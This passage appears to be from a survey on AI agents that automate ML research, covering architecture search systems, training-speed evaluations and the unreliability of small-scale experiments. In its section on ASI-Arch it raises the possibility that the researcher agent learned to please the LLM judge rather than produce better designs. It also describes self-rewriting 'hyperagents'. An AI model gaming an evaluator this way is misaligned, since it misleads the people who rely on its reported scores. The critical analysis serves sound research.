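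The software also had serious bugs. For much of the 27 days it scored models on the wrong data, and it silently ignored the agents' choice of loss function. Bugs affected about 8,975 experiments, and the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 as people fixed them. Li reports that the agents beat random search after 50 experiments, 0.985 against 0.965, but those scores do not match the 0.9245 that Li gives for the best design. Li also appears to have a connection to Orze, the software that ran the experiments.

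The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a better idea of what agents change when they can edit everything. People compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 with help from Claude Code. In that time, contestants cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

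Four of the records name an AI agent alongside a human. One agent combined several steps of the loss calculation into a single kernel, and another improved how a kernel reads memory. A third improved training across several GPUs and adjusted the connections that skip layers. The fourth raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter texts. METR rated all four records shallow or moderate, and all used or adapted existing ideas.

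Human contestants have gone further, inventing a new form of attention and the Muon optimiser, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted. But METR points out that the agents' records look much like other recent ones, and four are too few to show a difference. About a third of the records since January 2025 introduced a new idea. If agents introduced new ideas equally often, four records would still have a one-in-five chance of containing none. METR also does not know how much the human partners directed the agents, or how many attempts failed.

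One of these agents, Station, also found that the training program had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. Li's experiments had a similar fault, an ignored loss function, but the agents there mostly filled in forms, and people had to find the problem. An agent that can read and change the code can repair mistakes that a tuner can't, because a tuner can only vary a setting and see that nothing happens.

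### Making the training code run faster

Agents have also sped up training by improving the code that runs on the chip. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs an evolutionary search over a collection of programs. Gemini models propose changes to the programs, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes.

Google used AlphaEvolve on a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel has to cut each matrix into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory, and the best way to cut a matrix depends on its shape. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles that made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the engineers' rule. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

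Speeding up the kernel by 23% shortened the training run by only 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. But 1% of a very expensive training run is worth a lot of money, and Gemini had helped make its successors cheaper to train.

Anthropic has measured the same kind of skill over time by giving successive Claude models a program that trains a small language model and asking them to make the program run as fast as possible. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

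This is strong evidence that the models became much better at this sort of engineering within a year. It does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster, because the models start from unoptimised code, which leaves many easy gains. An agent cut training time by 11% in nanochat, which Karpathy had already tuned by hand. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, after a large team had optimised it. The comparison is rough, since the systems were different and AlphaEvolve changed only one kernel, but it is consistent with gains shrinking as the easy ones run out.

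### How much wider the search becomes

An agent that edits code can write a new layer, replace the optimiser or fix a bug that nobody anticipated. But so far the agents in autoresearch and the speedrun have mostly stayed close to the code they started with. Nearly all their changes leave a transformer that learns to predict text in much the same way as before.

The user's choices also limit the search. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent cannot change the training text. Yet changing that text produced the largest gain on the nanochat leaderboard, cutting the record time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A contributor found the new dataset after Karpathy had tried several others without success.

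Letting the agent choose the data would not be enough to fix this, because the score would no longer reliably measure improvement. Validation bits per byte depends on how predictable the test text is. When Karpathy switched datasets, the score fell from about 0.746 to 0.719, but the two figures are not comparable, according to nanochat. If the test text changed along with the training text, an agent could get a better score by choosing easier text.

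Karpathy therefore judges the leaderboard by CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. CORE allows comparison across datasets but is much noisier. In seven identical runs with the new text, it ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three runs fell below GPT-2's score of 0.2565, although the average was above it. An agent that used CORE to judge small edits would need to repeat each experiment many times.

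People also judge changes by standards that neither score measures. Karpathy may turn down a faster recipe if it makes the code bloated or too esoteric, and he requires changes to work for networks of every depth. In the speedrun, deep ideas and breakthroughs together contributed a factor of only about 1.5 to the 31-fold speed-up. One of them was Muon, which is also used in much larger models, though that use did not count in the contest.

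Karpathy claims that agents can improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has an efficient substitute. If he is right, agents could take over much of model tuning. Unfamiliar kinds of models would be harder for them, because such a model would almost always lose a five-minute comparison with a transformer that has had years of tuning.

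## Agents that design new architectures

Karpathy's agent left most of the network unchanged. Other groups have told agents to write new layers, then tested whether the resulting networks beat ones designed by people. Much of this work concerns linear attention. An ordinary attention layer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A linear attention layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token.

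In DeltaNet, a human design from 2021, the memory is a matrix S that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The layer computes a key k and a value v from each token and updates the memory like this:

S ← S + β (v − Sk) kᵀ

Sk is what the memory currently returns for that key, and v is what it should return. β sets how much of the error the update corrects. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the memory then returns exactly v. Earlier linear attention layers only added new entries, so the memory returned a mix of old and new values.

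### How ASI-Arch works

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that started from DeltaNet and ran 1,773 experiments with rewritten versions of DeltaNet's layer. The system has researcher, engineer and analyser agents and a shared memory. In the main run, the agents used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

For each experiment, the researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far, four of the next forty, and three notes from a collection of about 150 drawn from some 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes the code for a new layer and gives the reason for the change. Other model calls reject ideas too similar to earlier ones and check for mistakes, such as a layer that has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

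The engineer trains the network and sends any error messages to a debugging agent. It stops runs that are more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. The analyser compares the result with closely related designs to work out which change helped, and the memory stores its report for later rounds. The memory also ranks the designs by this formula:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in test scores) + judge's score]

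The function σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens for large values, so one very large gain cannot dominate the ranking. The judge is a language model that rates each design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty from 1 to 10. Its instructions put DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human-made design that can also discard stored information, at 10.

A third of the fitness score therefore comes from a language model judge, on a scale whose top score corresponds to an existing human design. The judge's score counts for more as the search goes on, because the two curves flatten. Xu and colleagues intended this, and they cite the judge's steadily rising scores as a sign of progress. But the scores may have risen only because the researcher agent learned to produce designs that the judge rates highly.

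The system also discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, since a gain that large usually means the layer has access to the answers. This is a sensible safeguard, but it would also reject a real breakthrough of that size.

According to Xu and colleagues, ASI-Arch has no fixed search space, unlike classical neural architecture search. It can write any code for the layer, but its instructions require it to leave the layer's inputs and outputs, the model's width and the number of attention heads unchanged. They also rule out ordinary attention because it takes too much compute. The agent cannot change the training text or what the model learns to predict, so it cannot invent a new paradigm.

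### Testing the headline result

The 1,773 experiments used networks of 20 million parameters. Xu and colleagues say that 1,350 of the designs (76%) beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters, which suggests the criteria were easy to meet. *ASI-Evolve*, a later paper from the same group (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), instead describes 1,350 as the number of candidates the system generated.

The group retested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters and called 105 of them state of the art. All 105 beat Gated DeltaNet on an average of seven tests, by between 0.27 and 2.48 points. These models had trained on only about three tokens per parameter, compared with about twenty under Chinchilla scaling. Five designs went on to a last round at 1.3 billion parameters, with these accuracies in per cent:

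| Model | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The five finalist designs gained an average of 0.56 points over DeltaNet, ranging from 0.07 to 0.97. Mamba2, a strong human design, had gained 0.34. The best finalist gained nearly three times as much as Mamba2, but luck probably contributed, since it was the highest of five results.

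The gains were also smaller on tests not used in the search, averaging 0.29 points against 0.77 on the others. This may be because the new tests are less sensitive to differences between such models, rather than because of overfitting. Mamba2 was not selected on any of these tests, yet it gained 0.71 points on those used in the search and lost 0.13 on the new ones.

A gain of 0.29 points is also very small. Scores on QA4MRE, one of the new tests, move in steps of 0.83 points, which implies that it has about 120 questions. One more correct answer on it raises a model's average over the six tests by 0.14 points.

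The evidence of improvement is stronger for how well the models predict text. All five had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia articles than DeltaNet, and the best reached 15.77, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2. ASI-Arch probably did find layers that learn somewhat more from the same text.

However, the finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware and used 42 to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more text in the time they took, but every model was trained on the same amount. Linear attention is meant to save computation, so the finalists' extra computation weakens the result considerably.

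### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace every component of every design to its source. The model attributed 51.7% of components to the notes on papers written by humans, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original ideas fell to 6.6% and the share from experiments rose to 44.8%.

These figures are rough because o3 and GPT-4.1 learned about many papers during training, and an idea reproduced from one of them could easily count as original.

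The winning designs look like careful combinations of known parts. The best one runs convolutions over nearby words alongside DeltaNet's memory and gives each path its own gate, which controls how much of that path's output gets through. Gates and convolutions were already common in human designs, and the 105 winners relied on them more heavily than the rest did. Unusual proposals, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, rarely succeeded.

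### What a steady count of discoveries measures

The number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly, at about six per hundred experiments. Xu and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs "grow steadily with compute" and show no sign of saturation.

A straight line shows that the system kept finding designs above a fixed threshold, but the designs may not have kept getting better. Once the search has found one layer that beats Gated DeltaNet, it can keep producing variants of that layer, and each one that passes the threshold adds to the count. Many of the 105 designs seem to be related. Some share a name, and about 78% of those from the second half of the search descend directly from a design in the first half.

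The best score so far would be a more useful measure, and it follows a quite different pattern. In a later rerun with a DeepSeek model, the best total score was 2.35 out of 3 after 20 results and still 2.35 after 100, then rose to 2.52. In the main run, the average loss and test scores of the top 50 designs did keep improving, but some of that improvement is probably luck, since each test had only 500 questions and a longer search has more chances of a fluke.

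Xu and colleagues ran the system twice with the DeepSeek model, for 120 results each time, and the two runs followed similar curves. This is a useful check, but the same group ran it, and only on the smallest networks. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The ASI-Evolve paper repeats the original architecture figures, so it isn't a replication.

The group has toned down some of its claims. The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and compared its 106 designs (now 105) to Move 37, a famous surprise move by DeepMind's Go program. The current title and abstract omit the comparison.

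The closest thing to outside support comes from a different system working on the same problem. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra and only 80 rounds of research, starting from Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer and stronger human design. Their best design adds a second, simpler memory, a vector whose contribution does not depend on what the layer is looking up.

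At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of test. The comparison was also fairer than ASI-Arch's because every model used the same total computation, which meant training slower designs on less text. Agents can evidently improve on good human-designed layers of this kind, though here too people had chosen the rest of the network in advance.

### Genesys and the ladder of scales

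Searching over architectures requires deciding how much compute to give each candidate. Genesys, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, tests many designs with little compute, then gives more compute to progressively fewer of them. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) report in *Language Modeling by Language Models* that Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them.

Genesys trained a thousand models of 14 million parameters on 0.7 billion tokens each at the bottom of this "ladder of scales", and five models of 350 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each at the top. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, each model at the top took about 1,800 times as much computation as one at the bottom, and the five together took about nine times as much as the thousand.

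Genesys started its search from five human designs, including the transformer and Mamba2. It stores each design as a tree of code units, such as an attention unit or a feedforward unit. To produce a new design, it rewrites one unit 75% of the time, combines units from two parent designs 20% of the time, and writes a design from scratch 5% of the time.

The system writes and checks one unit at a time because this reduces the amount of code it has to generate. Suppose a design has ten units and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will get all ten right in a single attempt only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so it needs about nine full attempts on average, or 93 units of code. If it keeps every unit that passes and retries only the failures, it needs an average of 12.5 units (10 / 0.8). In practice, 92% of proposals led to valid code, compared with about 6% when the model wrote the whole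 design at once.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much the Genesys search depends on papers and on its own experimental results. Over the first 300 designs, average fitness rose by 4.10 points with both, by 3.37 without access to papers, and by 2.20 without experimental results. Experimental results therefore contributed more than access to papers, although the model had already been trained on much of the literature.

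Progress slowed as the search went on. The gain was 5.87 points after 500 designs and 7.13 after 1,000. The last 500 designs added 1.26 points, less than a third of what the first 300 had added. This is one search with one measure of fitness, but it shows that returns can shrink even while the search keeps producing new designs.

Cheng and colleagues report that the new designs beat the human ones on six of nine tests at the largest size, but this is true only if we choose the best of the five new designs separately for each test. All five appear among the winners. The best single design from a thousand experiments, a variant of the transformer, averaged 61.81%, roughly the same as the ordinary transformer from 2017, which averaged 61.78%. The other four new designs did worse than the ordinary transformer.

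### Letting a classical algorithm finish the search

Language models may be better at inventing parts than at finding the best combination of them, so AgentNAS, a system built by Jeong and colleagues, gives the two jobs to different methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposes up to 160 complete networks and picks the best. It then divides that network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Regularised evolution, an older method of neural architecture search, then uses another 160 trials to search for the best combination.

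AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying satellite images to predicting the winner of a chess game. The network that the language model designed was enough on its own to win on ten of those 11. The model's designs improved quickly and then levelled off, and in several cases switching to classical search at that point worked better than asking the model for more ideas.

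The benefit of switching is modest. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten random seeds, the classical search gave a statistically significant improvement on three, including one where average error fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. On the other three, the average result was slightly worse after the search.

Random search in the same slots did about as well as evolution, and each did better on three of the six tasks. This matches the older NAS studies, in which the search space often mattered more than the algorithm, but here a language model made the space. On one image task, 160 random trials in Claude's space reached an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 random trials in a general space that people had designed got no lower than 69.1%.

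The classical algorithm is also limited to the options that the language model writes. In a physics task, every alternative that Sonnet wrote for a key layer used the same basic operation, so the search had nothing useful to choose. Claude Opus included a different operation, and the search selected it. Weaker models sometimes wrote slots that did not work. None of the tasks involved language modelling, so it is unclear how well this approach would work for large language models.

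### Ten weeks with a single agent

The averages in these studies don't show how an agent behaves from one experiment to the next. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent over about ten weeks, 2,400 GPU-hours and a hundred hypotheses. Vision transformers normally compare different parts of an image, but the agent worked on one that could compare only channels, which are the features the network extracts from the whole image.

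The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 96.59%, mostly by fixing an obvious gap in the starting design. Its first idea, adding a feedforward layer to each block, accounted for 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points gained, or about 80%. Nearly every transformer already has such a layer in each block.

The 80% also depends on the order in which the changes were made, because this kind of accounting makes an early fix to a weak network look enormous. When the agent removed the feedforward layer from a later version, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, presumably because other parts were by then doing some of what it had done.

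The agent had found the easy gains after 13 hypotheses. It then tried 29 more, mostly changes to settings, and only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. It did not detect that progress had stalled. The plateau ended when the two researchers gave it access to scientific papers, allowed it to change more of the code and told it to look for new mechanisms. The share of hypotheses that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%.

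The next 25 hypotheses raised accuracy by 1.49 points, compared with about one point during the plateau. That gain removed 30% of the remaining errors. Safdar and Saadeldin changed the tools and the instructions at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered. They used the same language model throughout, so a smarter agent doesn't explain the gain.

Some settings that had helped on CIFAR-10 hurt performance on larger datasets. On ImageNet, the agent tested 18 hypotheses and found two improvements, worth 0.26 points in total. The larger one came from adapting a published method for simplifying attention, which belonged to a family of methods the researchers had suggested. The agent then tried five small variations on it, all of which failed. It wrote in its notes that it should switch to a completely different kind of operation, but it kept proposing more variations.

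### Why keep-or-revert is greedy hill-climbing

Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this caution on the rule that the agent had to follow. It was the same rule as in autoresearch. In symbols, if x is the current design, x′ the new one and f the score:

keep x′ if f(x′) > f(x); otherwise keep x

This is hill-climbing, a search that accepts only changes that raise the score. It can't reach a better design if every route there passes through one worse than the current design. It stops when no available change improves the score.

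Suppose a network scores 90% and a new attention layer would raise that to 92%, but only with a lower learning rate. Adding the layer at the old learning rate gives 88%, so the agent reverts it. Lowering the learning rate without the layer gives 89%, so the agent reverts that too. It correctly records that each change failed on its own.

This problem is more serious when the agent takes small steps. An agent that changed the layer and the learning rate together would go straight from 90% to 92%, which the rule would allow. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to change one thing at a time, which made each result easier to interpret but kept nearly all its steps small. A more capable agent with more freedom could take larger steps, but when a large step fails, it is hard to tell which part was wrong.

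The agent also behaved in ways that the rule cannot explain. After a bold idea failed, it made several safe proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. It also kept returning to the same well-known papers. Safdar and Saadeldin judge that the rule contributed more to the agent's caution than these behaviors did, but they base that on reading the agent's records and did not test other rules.

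There are several ways to avoid getting stuck. ASI-Arch keeps 50 designs alive, and Genesys sometimes returns to poor ones. Liu and colleagues keep all 16 agents in play by choosing whose turn it is with a score like this (simplified here):

score = average past reward + c √(log(total turns) / this agent's turns)

An agent with good results gets more turns, but the system also favours agents that have had few, so it eventually tries each of them again. An agent earns a reward only if its design beats the team's best so far. In tests, choosing agents evenly produced weaker designs over the same 80 rounds. Progress also levelled off early when the agents did not each have a background in a different science.

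These comparisons are better evidence than a single history that the organisation of a search affects what it finds. But keeping many designs is not enough by itself, since ASI-Arch kept a pool of 50 designs and still settled on gates and convolutions.

The ten-week study covers one run of one agent on one problem, and no human researcher worked on the same task for comparison. Many of its later gains are too small to trust individually. An accuracy of 96% on the 10,000 images usually used to test CIFAR-10 models has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is as large as the average gain from a successful idea in the later stages. Another run might keep different changes and end with a different network.

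### Systems that change how they search

A search could also improve by changing its own rules. Researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere built "hyperagents" to do this, as described in The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part carries out a task and another rewrites the program, including itself. An archive stores successful versions for later ones to build on.

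The score for predicting which papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71, above a standard baseline of 0.63. Guessing between two answers should score well above zero, so the first version probably failed to give usable answers, and fixing that probably accounted for part of the gain. Without being told to, the agents also wrote themselves a memory and a tool to track their results.

Hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robotics were then given a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They achieved a gain of 0.63 within 50 rounds, while hyperagents without that practice gained nothing, so they had learned something general about improving a program. After more rounds they still seemed to have an advantage, but it was no longer statistically significant.

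People kept control of the tasks and the outer loop that ran the search. In early experiments, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing which version to build on. According to The Decoder, the rules they invented beat random choice but not human-written rules. None of the tasks was to design a neural network.

ASI-Evolve, the successor to ASI-Arch, works on training data and learning algorithms as well as architectures. Its best method for cleaning training text raised average test scores by 3.96 points. Its best algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by reward) beat GRPO, a common human-designed algorithm, by up to 12.5 points on a maths test.

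Xu and colleagues say that ASI-Evolve "evolves cognition itself". In practice, it writes an analysis of every experiment and retrieves the relevant ones later, so the researcher has better notes as the search goes on. It picks earlier experiments using one of four methods that people wrote. Xu Weixian, the lead researcher, said in an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that humans always provide the initial purpose and core ideas.

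New Atlas also misreads the 0.97 and 0.34 points from the architecture search when it describes the system as "nearly three times faster at improving itself". Those points measure the accuracy of small networks that the system designed, not the system's speed or any improvement in the system itself.

The underlying language model stayed the same in both projects. Hyperagents changed the program around the model, and ASI-Evolve changed the notes the model received. Such changes can make later research more productive, so they compound to some extent, but the model's ability to use better tools and notes still limits the gains. ASI-Evolve's data and training methods could in principle lift that limit, but a lab would first have to use them to train a new and much larger model, then put that model in charge of the search.

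## Why small experiments can pick the wrong design

Nearly every search described so far judged its designs on small models, because full-size tests cost too much to repeat. If a lab increases training text in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

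Small runs only have to rank designs in the same order as large runs, even if they don't predict how well the large model will do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) measures this by decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small and large models rank the same way. Decision accuracy can be high even when small runs get the top design wrong, which is the mistake that matters most. If small runs rank four designs A, B, C, D and large runs rank them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%, but the small runs pick A when B is better.

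### Two designs that change places

Suppose design A has a loss of 10·C^−0.05 and design B has a loss of 12·C^−0.06, where C is the training compute in arbitrary units. B starts out worse but improves faster:

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute A needs to match B, relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5.01 | 5.24 | 0.41 times |
| 10¹⁰ | 3.16 | 3.01 | 2.6 times |
| 10¹⁴ | 2.00 | 1.73 | 16 times |

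The two losses are equal when C^0.01 = 1.2, at a C of about 8 × 10⁷. A search that runs only at 10⁶ discards B, and repeating the test at that size makes the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. If the lab later trains at 10¹⁴, it uses 16 times as much compute as it needed to.

ASI-Arch and Genesys both retested their best designs in larger models. Retesting can detect a design whose lead disappears with size, but it can't correct the mistake of rejecting B, because B is never retested.

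### The transformer's growing advantage

The transformer seems to be a real example of such a design. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. AdamW gave a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding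 word order gave 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered.

At this size, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gives 21.7, which is too high because the improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, but the 22,000-fold figure is still roughly 290 times as large.

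They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The LSTM's loss above an irreducible 1.9 fell as C^−0.067, where C is training compute, and the modern transformer's fell as C^−0.093. For a transformer with the old components, it fell as C^−0.089. Switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore changed the slope, while several years of later improvements to the transformer barely changed it.

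The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its loss falls faster as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 1.3 × 10²² calculations, a typical amount of compute for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. They estimate a factor of 3.7 from better balancing model size and data and 2.6 from everything else, for a combined factor of about 3,360.

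The two fitted lines, extended to smaller amounts of compute, meet at around 10¹³ calculations, and below that the LSTM would perform better. This figure is rough because the fits use runs above 10¹⁶, but it suggests that a search using small enough models would have given no reason to switch from the LSTM.

If they are right, the measured speed of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. They consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A lab could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years by training larger models, without inventing anything.

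### How reliable the extrapolation is

The factor of 352 comes from extending the fitted lines by several orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slopes can change it substantially. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger. Even when they held the curve fixed at a point they had measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. In each case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

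The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Both models received the same learning-rate search, but researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho, who led the estimate of 22,000, responded to the first version of the paper. He accepts that scale-dependent inventions probably explain much of the measured progress but objects to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better training data, which the MIT group did not test, may account for a large part. He reasons partly that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

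Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect. They count mixture-of-experts layers as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² calculations and another of a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. Although the estimates differ, both imply that a small test would undervalue mixture-of-experts layers, one of the most widely used changes to the transformer.

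Forethought also points out that a design like the transformer becomes easier to notice as compute budgets grow. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM at today's scale, so finding the design takes less skill when there is enough compute.

### Which changes to the transformer survive

The opposite mistake, choosing a design that looks good only when it is small, is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

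Researchers documented this problem before AI agents began designing networks. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in a shared setting and found that many did not improve results. The study compared codebases and tasks but did not compare model sizes.

A year later, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found. These are its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

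| Parameters, ordinary / Evolved | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million / 19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| 60 million / 79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| 223 million / 218 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| 738 million / 1.0 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| 2.9 billion / 2.2 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

On SuperGLUE, the Evolved Transformer had a small lead at the two smallest sizes but lost by three points at the largest. Anyone choosing by SuperGLUE scores at those two sizes would have picked the design that did worse at the largest. On a reading test called SQuAD, however, the Evolved Transformer was behind at every size.

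Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute, although it was not the best at every size. Performer, an early design with linear attention, scaled especially badly. Going from 223 million to 738 million parameters improved its score for predicting text by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. ASI-Arch's layers are much newer but belong to the same broad family of linear-attention designs, and the system did most of its searching with models of 20 million parameters.

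Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the 2021 exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change, using the same text and settings, and averaged its accuracy on 12 tests. They also trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only two changes beat the unmodified model by a margin that chance was unlikely to produce.

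One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters. Training broke down at nearly the same point in all three attempts. HybridNorm applies normalisation after some of the network's layers, which becomes less stable as networks get deeper, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

The small tests did separate good changes from bad ones. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the unmodified model, and two clear failures stayed far behind. But the order among the seven changed, with the best falling to sixth and the sixth rising to first. Most of them had been too close together at 1.2 billion parameters for a single run to separate, so luck may explain much of the reshuffling. A search could use such a test to reject bad ideas, but it would often pick the wrong design as the best.

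### Poor tuning as a rival explanation

Lourie and colleagues think small experiments have a bad reputation mainly because researchers tune them badly. When they drew settings at random, 7.9% of draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Someone who tries four random draws therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the small model and a 73% chance with the larger one. A quick comparison of two small models may only show which design better suits the default settings.

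One study fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With four combinations of settings at each size, the researchers could see no law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of models several times larger.

Lourie and colleagues then tried the method on a question that had taken the field about three years to settle, whether normalisation should come before or after each layer. Results from small models supported putting it before, which is now standard. But the result depended partly on judgement. The fitted curves implied that normalising afterwards would do better at sizes beyond those tested if each design could have its own irreducible loss, but not if both shared the same one. They chose normalising before, which was easier to tune and did better near the sizes they had measured. They also knew the accepted answer in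 advance, which an agent testing a new layer would not.

Larger experiments can also be unreliable. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that a common academic set-up, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, was too noisy to separate most architectures. This is a reason for caution about ASI-Arch's last round, which also used 1.3 billion parameters and found an average gain of about half a point. Part 4.2 (2026) warns that a larger comparison can still mislead if researchers tune the new design more carefully than the old one.

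Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models with different architectures have similar abilities if they are trained on the same data and reach the same loss. Zhao and colleagues found an exception when they replaced the softmax function in attention, which makes each word's attention weights add up to one. Using a sigmoid, which does not impose that constraint, raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 points. Loss may be a reliable measure for modest changes but not for changes to attention, which many architecture searches try to improve.

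### Fitting slopes and transferring settings

One remedy is to test each design at several sizes and compare how fast they improve. In the invented example, raising compute from 10⁵ to 10⁶ cuts A's loss by 10.9% and B's by 12.9%, so B is already visibly improving faster. But if B's loss at 10⁶ came out 1% too high, the curves would appear to cross at 1.4 × 10¹⁰ instead of 8 × 10⁷. With the same error, starting from 10⁴ instead of 10⁵ would lower the estimate to about 10⁹. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend testing a few widely spaced sizes rather than many close together.

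Predictions from small runs can work very well within a familiar design. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. It also points out that small runs alone can't establish that a prediction will hold at a larger size.

Even a curve that fits the data closely can lead to the wrong design. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) used models of 35 million parameters to decide how often a model of 50 million should repeat a limited training text. Where the curve fitted best, it led to 48 repetitions, but 32 gave a lower loss.

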